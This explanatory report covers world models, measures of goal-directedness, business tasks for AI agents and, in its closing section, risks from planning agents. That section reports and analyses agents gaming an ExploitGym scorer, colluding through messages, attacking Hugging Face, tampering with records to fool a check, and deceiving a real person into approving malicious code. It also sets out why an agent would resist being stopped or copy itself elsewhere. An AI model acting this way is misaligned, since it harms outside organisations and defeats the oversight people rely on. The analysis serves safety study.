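The 2025 theorem implies that no agent can become reliably good at a wide range of long-range goals without acquiring a world model, which supports LeCun. Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build world models explicitly, since agents have to learn one anyway. But the theorem applies to any kind of agent, so it is also consistent with the leading laboratories' expectation that reinforcement learning will produce a world model inside an ordinary network. It doesn't establish which method needs less data.

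The proof shows that a system that succeeds at goals must have a world model. It does not affect Bengio's proposal, because it leaves open whether a system could have such a model without pursuing goals. It also gives supporters of guaranteed safe AI a possible source of world models, since a verifier might extract one from a capable agent.

On balance, the 2024 theorem supports people who doubt that observation is enough. Richens and Everitt note that if an agent's training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't adapt to all the changes. This point and the causal hierarchy theorem together support Silver and Sutton's case for learning by acting, and Bengio's insistence on keeping several causal theories until an experiment can distinguish them.

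Both theorems also limit what any method can achieve. If nobody can model a market well enough to predict how it responds, no agent can be sure of reaching distant goals in it. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents in such settings will have to keep learning as they act, only as fast as results arrive.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

To apply these results to present systems, researchers need to know how goal-directed those systems are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is.

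In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. To predict its behaviour, an observer assumes that it values the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1, and that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected value of the action)

Here β is how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. At zero it moves at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more consistently. The observer picks the β that best predicts the mouse and compares the result with random guessing:

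goal-directedness = average log-probability of the mouse's actions under the best β − log(1/2)

If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Subtracting ln(1/2), which is −0.69, gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time and scores 0. Its movements are perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict them.

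Usefully, doubling all the values doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the odd result that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends just as much on where the cheese is.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. If a lamp always hangs over the cheese, the mouse also scores 0.69 for seeking light, and only moving the lamp would show which goal it has. The paper also objects to searching inside a system for goals that nobody has specified, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The criticism is less damaging when developers have given a system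 a task and want to know how hard it pursues that task.

### Ability and effort

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

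If the mouse can't do better than 80% because its sense of smell is poor, it is using all of its ability and scores 1 on this measure, although it scored only 0.19 on the earlier one.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Someone who measures an 8 cm block and an 8.5 cm block once each will get them in the wrong order about a third of the time. With 16 measurements of each, this falls to about 4%.

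The study first tested how accurately each model estimated a height when that was its only job. It then used those errors to simulate how tall a tower the model could build if it took the same care in the larger task. Other tasks required the models to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, one action in five failed at random, and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions.

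Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring, but the difference could be due to chance because it was so small. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only a little.

In another test, closer to the everyday meaning of pursuing a goal, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed partway through, and the model could then give up or start again. Everitt and colleagues found that their ratio agreed with other measures of this kind. But they ran all these tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models because those often made up the environment's responses. The results are therefore weak evidence about late-2026 models, which have had far more reinforcement learning on long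 tasks.

### Plans inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a system planned an action or learned it as a habit. The clearest evidence of planning from inside a language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for the second line before it had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

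This is an editing test like those on Othello-GPT, and the model passed it. The model had picked an ending for the line and chosen the words leading up to it, even though its original training rewarded it for predicting one token at a time. However, the plan covered only a single line of verse, and the model controlled every word of it, whereas a plan to win back a customer depends on what the customer does.

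*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Bush and colleagues, found something closer to planning in an environment. The agent had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, by trial and error, without a built-in world model. Probes of its internal activity could predict where it would push the boxes, and editing those internal plans changed its moves. Model-free training can therefore produce an agent that plans, as the laboratories expect.

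More recently, researchers have looked for plans in language models that act or write code. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour can mislead, because a system with harmful goals might behave well whenever that served them. Its method compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones and uses probes to read what the agent represents about its surroundings and its next several steps. This can separate failures caused by a wrong world model from failures to pursue the goal. If an agent walks into a locked door and a probe shows that it represented the door as open, its world model was wrong, but it may still have been pursuing the goal.

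*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies models as they write programs. A task such as sorting a list has sub-goals, such as merging two sorted halves, and each can be coded in many ways. The paper looks for internal activity that represents the coming sub-goal without fixing the exact tokens. It describes models as similarly holding goals at different levels of detail and moving to the next sub-goal when one is complete. Such a representation is closer to a goal than a chosen rhyme is. To show that the model is goal-directed, researchers would also need to block its usual way of reaching the sub-goal and see whether it finds another.

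### Discovering the goal

Nearly all of these tests tell the system what to achieve. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was released in March 2026, frontier models could do almost none of this. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score among them, 0.50%, according to a revised version of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

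The same report also gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and returns its actions to the game. The foundation obtained 62.7% with the standard harness it uses for every company's models, and it uses this score for comparisons. It obtained 99.9% with a harness that includes features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Both results date from the same day, so the gap does not show progress over time. It may reflect how well the model keeps track of what it has already tried, which matters in practice to any company that builds an agent around a model.

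Either score is good evidence that systems which began as text predictors can work out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. The rise also suggests that newer models gather information much better than the models that measured too few blocks in 2025, although the two tests are very different.

The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra has reached general intelligence. The games leave out much of what makes long-range goals difficult. A bad move does little harm, and the player doesn't wait months to see its effect. Each game also has one fixed goal, whereas the 2025 theorem concerns agents that can reach many different goals in one environment. A system that has learned to win a game may have a complete model of its rules, or only as much as it needed for that one goal.

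## Which business tasks planning systems could take over

Winning an unfamiliar game doesn't show that a system could run a marketing budget, but many business tasks are much less demanding. Some need only a forecast, and others follow established steps. The table sorts tasks by what they require.

| Kind of work | Example | What causal knowledge adds | What planning adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a label | Flagging a suspicious payment | Little, unless people change their behaviour in response | Nothing |
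| Carrying out a known procedure | Issuing equipment to an employee | Awareness of side effects | A way to recover when a step fails |
| Choosing an intervention | Setting a price or scheduling a repair | The effect of each option | The later costs and benefits of each option |
| Pursuing an outcome over weeks | Winning back lost customers | The effects of actions as conditions change | The choice and order of the steps |

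A bank can train a predictor on old payments and check its flags against confirmed fraud within weeks. But a company that sets the wrong price may not find out for a year, and even then it won't know what a different price would have earned.

### Deciding when to repair a machine

Companies make mistakes when they use a forecast to choose an intervention. Suppose a vibrating factory pump has a 30% chance of breaking down within a month if nobody repairs it, and a 2% chance if somebody does. Engineers repair nine in ten vibrating pumps, so 4.8% of them break down (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%). A predictor with data on vibration but not on repairs will forecast a 4.8% chance of breakdown for the next vibrating pump, whether or not anyone repairs it.

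A repair costs $5,000 and a breakdown costs $50,000. A manager who takes 4.8% as the risk of a breakdown without the repair will expect waiting to cost $2,400, and will cancel the repair. Waiting would actually cost $15,000 on average, while repairing would cost $6,000, including the remaining 2% risk of a breakdown. Like the renewal forecast that ignored discounts, the 4.8% prediction is accurate only while people keep acting as before.

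Planning adds options that combine several steps. Suppose the factory will close for maintenance in two weeks, when a repair would cost only $1,000 because it wouldn't interrupt production. Running the pump slowly until then would lose $1,000 of output and cut the risk of a breakdown to 4% for those two weeks. If the risk is 1% for the rest of the month, the plan costs about $4,500, which is less than an immediate repair. Slowing the pump makes sense only because a cheap repair will follow.

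### Simulators for cars and robots

A self-driving car company could test new software by replaying recorded trips, but the other cars in a recording can't react. If the software brakes earlier than the original driver, the car behind will still follow its recorded path and run into it. A useful simulator has to predict how other road users would respond, which makes it a world model in the sense of a transition function.

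Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, uses Google DeepMind's Genie 3 in its driving simulations, and DeepMind has used the model's successor, Genie 4, to try out robot scenarios. These uses show that companies find generated worlds helpful, but not how accurately those worlds predict the effects of a car's or robot's actions. In Cai and colleagues' paired tests, video generators were poor at predicting the effect of a slippery surface, which could be a serious fault when testing brakes.

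Testing driving software in simulation before release is one of the safer uses of an imperfect world model. The simulator can run slower than real time, and engineers can repeat important cases on a test track before the software controls a car in traffic.

### Running a coffee shop

Businesses have no safe place to test their decisions, so researchers have started with simulated companies. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a world model of a business and plans with it. Several of these researchers work at Skyfall AI, whose research promotes world models for business.

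The system treats certain and uncertain effects differently. A pizzeria that buys a better oven will certainly pay for it and cook faster, and may also please more customers and sell more pizzas. A language model writes ordinary code for the certain effects, and the system corrects the code when its output doesn't match recorded results.

For the uncertain effects, the system builds a graph of which variables influence which. The language model proposes links from a written description of the business, then a search adds and removes links to raise this score:

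score = (1/|D|) log p(D | E) − λ₁ |E| / |V|² + λ₂ log p(E | description)

E is the set of links, D the recorded data and V the set of variables. The first term rewards a graph for fitting the data, and the second penalises extra links. The third uses the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the links are consistent with the description. This term uses general knowledge from text to help choose between graphs that fit the data about equally well. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

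Lymperopoulos and colleagues tested this in a simulated coffee shop, where an agent set prices and managed stock for 50 days. They gave the same type of planner different models of the uncertain effects.

| Model of uncertain effects | Average final budget |
|---|---|
| Graph learned from data and a language model's knowledge | 9,951 |
| Each variable predicted separately | 4,853 |
| Graph learned from data alone | 1,670 |
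| Variables linked in a chain in random order | 988 |

All four models predicted the shop's next state about equally well. The shop changed little from day to day, so a model could forecast tomorrow from today without knowing what caused what. But a planner has to predict the effects of changes that the shop hasn't made. The best model learned that satisfied customers increase the number of customers on the same day, which the description didn't mention. The model that predicted each variable separately missed this effect, and the shop sometimes went bankrupt under its planner. Incorrect links did even more harm than having no links, and the best graph also contained a false link between coffee and milk stocks.

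In a simulated theme park, planners with the full model survived all 50 days in about 95% of runs. Survival fell to 29% when the model predicted the uncertain variables separately, and was 27% with a rival system that asked a language model to predict each step. The rival system took about 20 times as long per prediction, however, so it could explore fewer plans in the same hour. Planning also mattered, because even with a perfect simulator, planners had to look at least two actions ahead to detect the benefits of hiring staff.

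These tests make the method look somewhat better than it is, because both relied on a true simulator, which no real business has. In the coffee shop, the planner used the simulator for all the effects that involved no chance. In the theme park, the system learned from good runs produced by a planner with access to the simulator.

### Choosing an offer for each customer

In May 2026, Niimi (2026), in *Three-in-One World Model*, proposed a world model for marketing. One network summarises a shopper's age, income, recent visits, purchases and past offers in 112 numbers. A second, much smaller network combines that summary with today's offers to predict whether the shopper will visit or buy. Since the first network never receives today's offers, the user can keep the summary fixed and switch an offer on or off:

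estimated effect = predicted chance of purchase with the sale − predicted chance without it

Niimi calls this counterfactual inference, though in Pearl's terms it estimates the effect of an intervention.

The test used 1,024 simulated shoppers over a year. Each had a hidden sensitivity to price, a responsiveness to promotions and an underlying preference for buying. Niimi compared the world model's forecasts with an ordinary network's by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. For purchases, the world model scored 0.677 and the ordinary network 0.678, so the world model was no better at forecasting.

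It was better than five standard methods at ranking shoppers by how much a sale would influence them. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.548 with the shoppers' true price sensitivity, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The best standard method reached 0.406 and the other four 0.161 or less. For notifications, where the traits were easier to separate, the gap was smaller, at 0.625 against 0.579.

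But the estimated effects of a sale correlated even more strongly with shoppers' underlying preference for buying (−0.597). In this simulation, income and age affect both this preference and price sensitivity, so keen buyers tend to care less about price. The model may have partly identified unenthusiastic shoppers rather than price-sensitive ones, and Niimi accepts that the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. The evidence also comes from one random run of one simulated market. A retailer would need a randomised trial with real customers before relying on the rankings.

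### Procedures with hidden side effects

Enterprise software often does things that the user never sees, which can make even known procedures harder to delegate than they seem. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ServiceNow, which companies use to manage equipment, technical problems and staff accounts. The researchers, who work at Skyfall AI, used ServiceNow's free developer version with artificial data. Their test system contained more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are programs that run automatically when certain records change.

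In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee who already has three. The first assignment triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's security clearance, because anyone with more than three items loses a level. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away equipment the employee is no longer cleared to have. The agent receives only messages that its own actions succeeded.

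Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks that took 13 steps on average. They ran the tasks with the software's ordinary responses and again with a log of every database change. The table shows how often each model completed a task, and how often it did so without breaking a rule.

| Model | Completed, ordinary responses | Completed without a violation | Completed, with change log | Completed without a violation, with change log |
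|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Each task counts for 2%, so the small differences between models mean little. The gap between completing a task and completing it correctly is much larger. With ordinary responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of them, which a company checking only for completion would have missed.

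Nobody told the agents how the workflows operated, and an agent can't deduce an arbitrary rule it has never seen. A new employee would probably make some of the same mistakes. But hidden information wasn't the only problem, because the best model still failed 70% of the time with change logs that supplied much of it.

The models also did badly when Gupta and colleagues asked them to predict the database changes that an action would cause. On average, their predictions overlapped with the true changes by less than 30%. Updating one report of a technical problem could cause 88 changes in four tables. However, about three-quarters of the errors came from confusing a readable name with the database's internal identifier, which is a simpler fault than misunderstanding cause and effect.

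Gupta and colleagues recommend that agents predict the change log before acting, compare the prediction with what happens, and use small test actions to discover hidden rules. Companies could let agents do this on a copy of the company software. All four models date from late 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but newer models still need a way to learn each company's rules.

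### How long a task agents can complete

To pursue an outcome over weeks, an agent must be able to complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes the best-known measurements of this ability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert needs, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 80% horizon is the length at which the agent would succeed four times in five.

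METR runs each agent six times on each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the agent's 80% horizon is four hours, because 1 / (1 + 4/16) = 0.8. Its 95% horizon would be only about 50 minutes, and its 99% horizon about ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

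Those imaginary figures are close to the ones METR added for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, take people eight hours or more. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

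The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The horizons' doubling time, recently about four months, changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

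A doubling also doesn't always represent the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from two to 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this effect can't explain their recent progress.

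METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Drawing up a marketing strategy is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program that comes with tests.

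### Real work inside AI companies

METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. Its test tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten knowledge. METR also bases the horizon on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the project would often be faster.

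OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which is close to predicting a label, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

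In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these data with METR's chart. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with METR's four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. Both companies measured success on their own staff's work, so the exact ratio between these figures and METR's isn't very meaningful. But METR's own warnings would lead one to expect a gap in this direction.

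### When delegation pays

An agent doesn't need to be perfect to be worth using. Suppose a completed task is worth 100 and a failure that nobody notices costs 300. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average gain from delegating without a check is

100p − 300(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above 75%. Now suppose a check costs 20 and catches 90% of failures before they do any harm. Only 10% of failures still cost 300, so the average gain becomes

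100p − 30(1 − p) − 20

This is positive when p is above about 38%. So the agent whose horizons METR might put at 16 and four hours could take on tasks of up to about five hours without a check, and up to about 26 hours with one.

The table compares the two policies.

| Chance of success | Gain without a check | Gain with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −140 | 2 |
| 60% | −60 | 28 |
| 80% | 20 | 54 |
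| 95% | 80 | 73.5 |

Above a success rate of about 93%, failures are so rare that checking every task costs more than it saves. A company should also compare the agent with its present staff. If a person could do the task without mistakes for 60, the company would gain 40, and a checked agent would need a success rate of about 69% to match that.

The calculation depends heavily on how many failures the check catches. If it catches only 60%, the agent has to succeed about 64% of the time to break even. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The equipment example in ServiceNow is even harder to check, because the damage appears in records the agent didn't directly change.

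High reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). With the costs above, delegating that work without a check would lose 58 per task on average. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its reliability per step rises to 99.5% and its chance of success to 78%. Delegation then gains about 11 per task. A world model could help the agent avoid errors by predicting a step's result before the agent takes it, and detect errors by comparing the actual result with the prediction.

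### What companies report

People's estimates of their productivity gains can be much higher than the change in results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) covers METR's 11-week investigation of the company. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Anthropic had METR remove some evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't easily decide between the two explanations.

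OpenAI also reports more measurable research activity, but as TechRadar notes, that doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress. Agents may speed up only part of the work. Software developers, for example, write code, but they also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of the work behind a software release, and an agent makes it four times as fast. The company can then release software only 43% more often:

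1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 4) = 1.43

Even an agent that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 67%, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

Heavy use can also be expensive. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October, and that usage at the 90th percentile was $23,000. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. Few other companies could justify spending thousands of dollars a day on an ordinary employee's work.

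Investors are backing both sides of the argument over world models. LeCun's company, AMI, has raised money, and the chip maker AMD has bought World Labs. Anthropic, which builds on language models, recently had what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster stock market debut. These deals reflect what investors expect the technology to earn, but they don't test whether it can plan.

### What limits adoption

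Sceptics argue that better models won't help most companies much until they solve problems with data, liability and the way they organise work.

The data problem is clearest for choosing interventions. The coffee shop model learned from 90 recorded runs of up to 50 days each. One real shop would need more than 12 years to collect that much data. A chain with 90 similar shops could collect it in 50 days, but only if the shops tried different prices. Companies may also withhold data they already have. Gupta and colleagues note that full change logs are costly, slow the software and often require special access rights.

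Greater liability raises the success rate an agent needs for delegation to break even. If an unnoticed failure costs 3,000 instead of 300, an agent whose work is checked must succeed 80% of the time, rather than 38%. If the check catches 99% of failures instead of 90%, the required rate falls back to 38%. A company facing such high losses might therefore gain more from better checks than from a better model. The losses may also fall on outsiders, as they did when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

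Reorganisation takes time because the work around the agent has to change too. In the software example, making coding four times as fast raised releases by 43%. If the company also halved the time it spent on everything else, releases would rise by 150%. Halving that time might mean changing who approves a release or how much testing each one needs, and a better coding model can't make those decisions for the company.

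The sceptics' case is strong for prices, repairs and other decisions where trials are slow and mistakes are expensive, but weaker for work that a company can check quickly and cheaply. In March, agents completed 23% of OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks, which would have lost money at the original costs even with a check. By October they completed 46%, which would have made a small profit of about 10 per task. That improvement came from better models and tools, without any change in the cost of a failure or the quality of the check.

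## Does planning toward goals make AI more dangerous?

The break-even calculations for delegation assume that every failure costs the same. That suits a system that only predicts, because its failures are wrong answers. If a model overestimates how many customers will renew, the harm depends on what people do with the estimate. An agent that plans can do harm even when its predictions are right. Suppose a company tells an agent to raise renewals, and the agent hides the cancellation page. Renewals rise as it predicted, but complaints rise too. If the company restores the page, the agent may find another way to make cancelling difficult, because its goal hasn't changed.

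Planners also make ordinary mistakes, and often the only result is that the plan fails. When a planner competently pursues the wrong outcome, the problem is harder to notice because the metric the company is watching improves.

### How agents come to pursue the wrong outcome

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without breaking in. As far as the investigators know, the scorer would have accepted these flags.

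In goal misgeneralisation, the designers reward the right thing, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

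An agent has an instrumental incentive to do anything that would help it achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. It invented several identities and used them to press a real person to approve malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but deception would have helped it solve the challenge.

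### What it is worth to avoid being stopped

Safety researchers worry most about an agent's incentive to avoid interruption. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 1 and not finishing at 0, and expects a 20% chance that a supervisor will stop it. Complying then has an expected value of 0.80. If the agent can prevent the stop with a loss of 0.05, perhaps from delay, that plan is worth 0.95. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the stop even if it doesn't value its own survival.

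A myopic agent has no incentive to prevent its supervisor from stopping it, because doing so reduces its reward now and the benefit comes only later. For an agent that plans ahead, the incentive grows with the length of the task. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1, preventing a stop reduces that by 0.05, and the supervisor has a 1% chance of stepping in each day. Prevention isn't worthwhile for a one-day task, but it is for a six-day task, where the total chance of a stop is 5.9%. Over 22 days, that chance reaches about 20%.

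Designers could add a penalty. In general, the agent gains by preventing the stop if

chance of a stop > cost of preventing it + penalty

With a 20% chance and a cost of 0.05, any penalty above 0.15 makes complying the better choice. But the penalty only covers actions the designers foresaw. Suppose they penalise an agent for disabling its off switch, and it finds that it can instead keep a second copy of itself running elsewhere at a cost of 0.10. That plan is worth 0.90, still more than complying. And if the designers catch only half of all attempts to disable the switch, the penalty has to exceed 0.30 to have the same effect on average.

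### Finding incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram can show whether such an incentive is possible before anyone estimates the numbers. It contains the agent's decision, the outcome it values and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Its choice of posts affects clicks directly, but also through the user's opinions:

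posts → opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive as an incentive to influence a variable because that variable affects the agent's score. Applying their definition means working out how often the user would click on the usual posts if different posts had already shaped the user's opinions. Suppose the user would click 12% of the time, compared with 10% if their opinions hadn't changed. The posts are the same in both cases, so the change in opinions accounts for the entire two-point difference.

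For a single decision, the incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. If there is such a chain, some numbers would create the incentive, but the real ones might not.

The stopping example has the chain

action → whether the supervisor stops the agent → whether the task gets finished

Designers can break this chain by making it impossible for the agent to influence the supervisor, or by making the agent's reward independent of whether it is stopped. A myopic agent doesn't have this chain, because the result it optimizes for comes before the stop. A penalty leaves the chain in place and only makes influencing the supervisor less rewarding, so the incentive can return if the agent finds a method that incurs a smaller penalty.

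Earlier versions of the theory were too broad. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defined incentives by whether an agent would benefit from being able to set a variable to any value. By that definition, a delivery robot has an incentive to control the weather. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticized this definition for including events the agent can't bring about, and proposed one limited to what the agent's decision can influence. The 2019 paper also considered a question-answering system that could benefit from changing the world with its answers, as in the bank run example.

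The method depends on a complete diagram. A diagram of OpenAI's July test based on the designers' intentions would have had no arrows between agents, because OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The theory also describes what the best possible agent would do, so a less able agent may never discover an incentive that the diagram shows.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began a set of ExploitGym tests with tens of thousands of agents. Some agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit didn't allow a break-in. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

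By then the agents could produce the flags. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine a record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Much of what they did over the next few days was an attempt to fool this check, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never implemented.

They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Everitt and colleagues' framework calls this motive "value of information". A variable has value of information if learning it before a decision would improve the agent's best possible result.

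Most of the evidence is consistent with agents narrowly pursuing a high score. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed interest in tampering with those records. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said their aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The faulty set-up also mattered, since the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

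Other findings are harder to explain by each agent pursuing its own score. Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances, to get information for the group. Organisers often recruited agents that were running out of budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so these agents had little to lose. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

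This doesn't establish that any agent had a goal that would outlast its task. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs had ended and the attack had produced little of use against the scorer. But OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its systems after 13 July, the last day the investigators covered. The investigators also didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

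Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the agents' actions as an unintended "byproduct" of trying to solve the evaluation. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell called the episode a significant loss of control and warned that something similar could happen in financial markets. These descriptions can both be right, since OpenAI was explaining what caused the actions while Russell was describing their result.

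### AISI's runs and an impossible task

AISI ran its cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by one agent, so these figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere.

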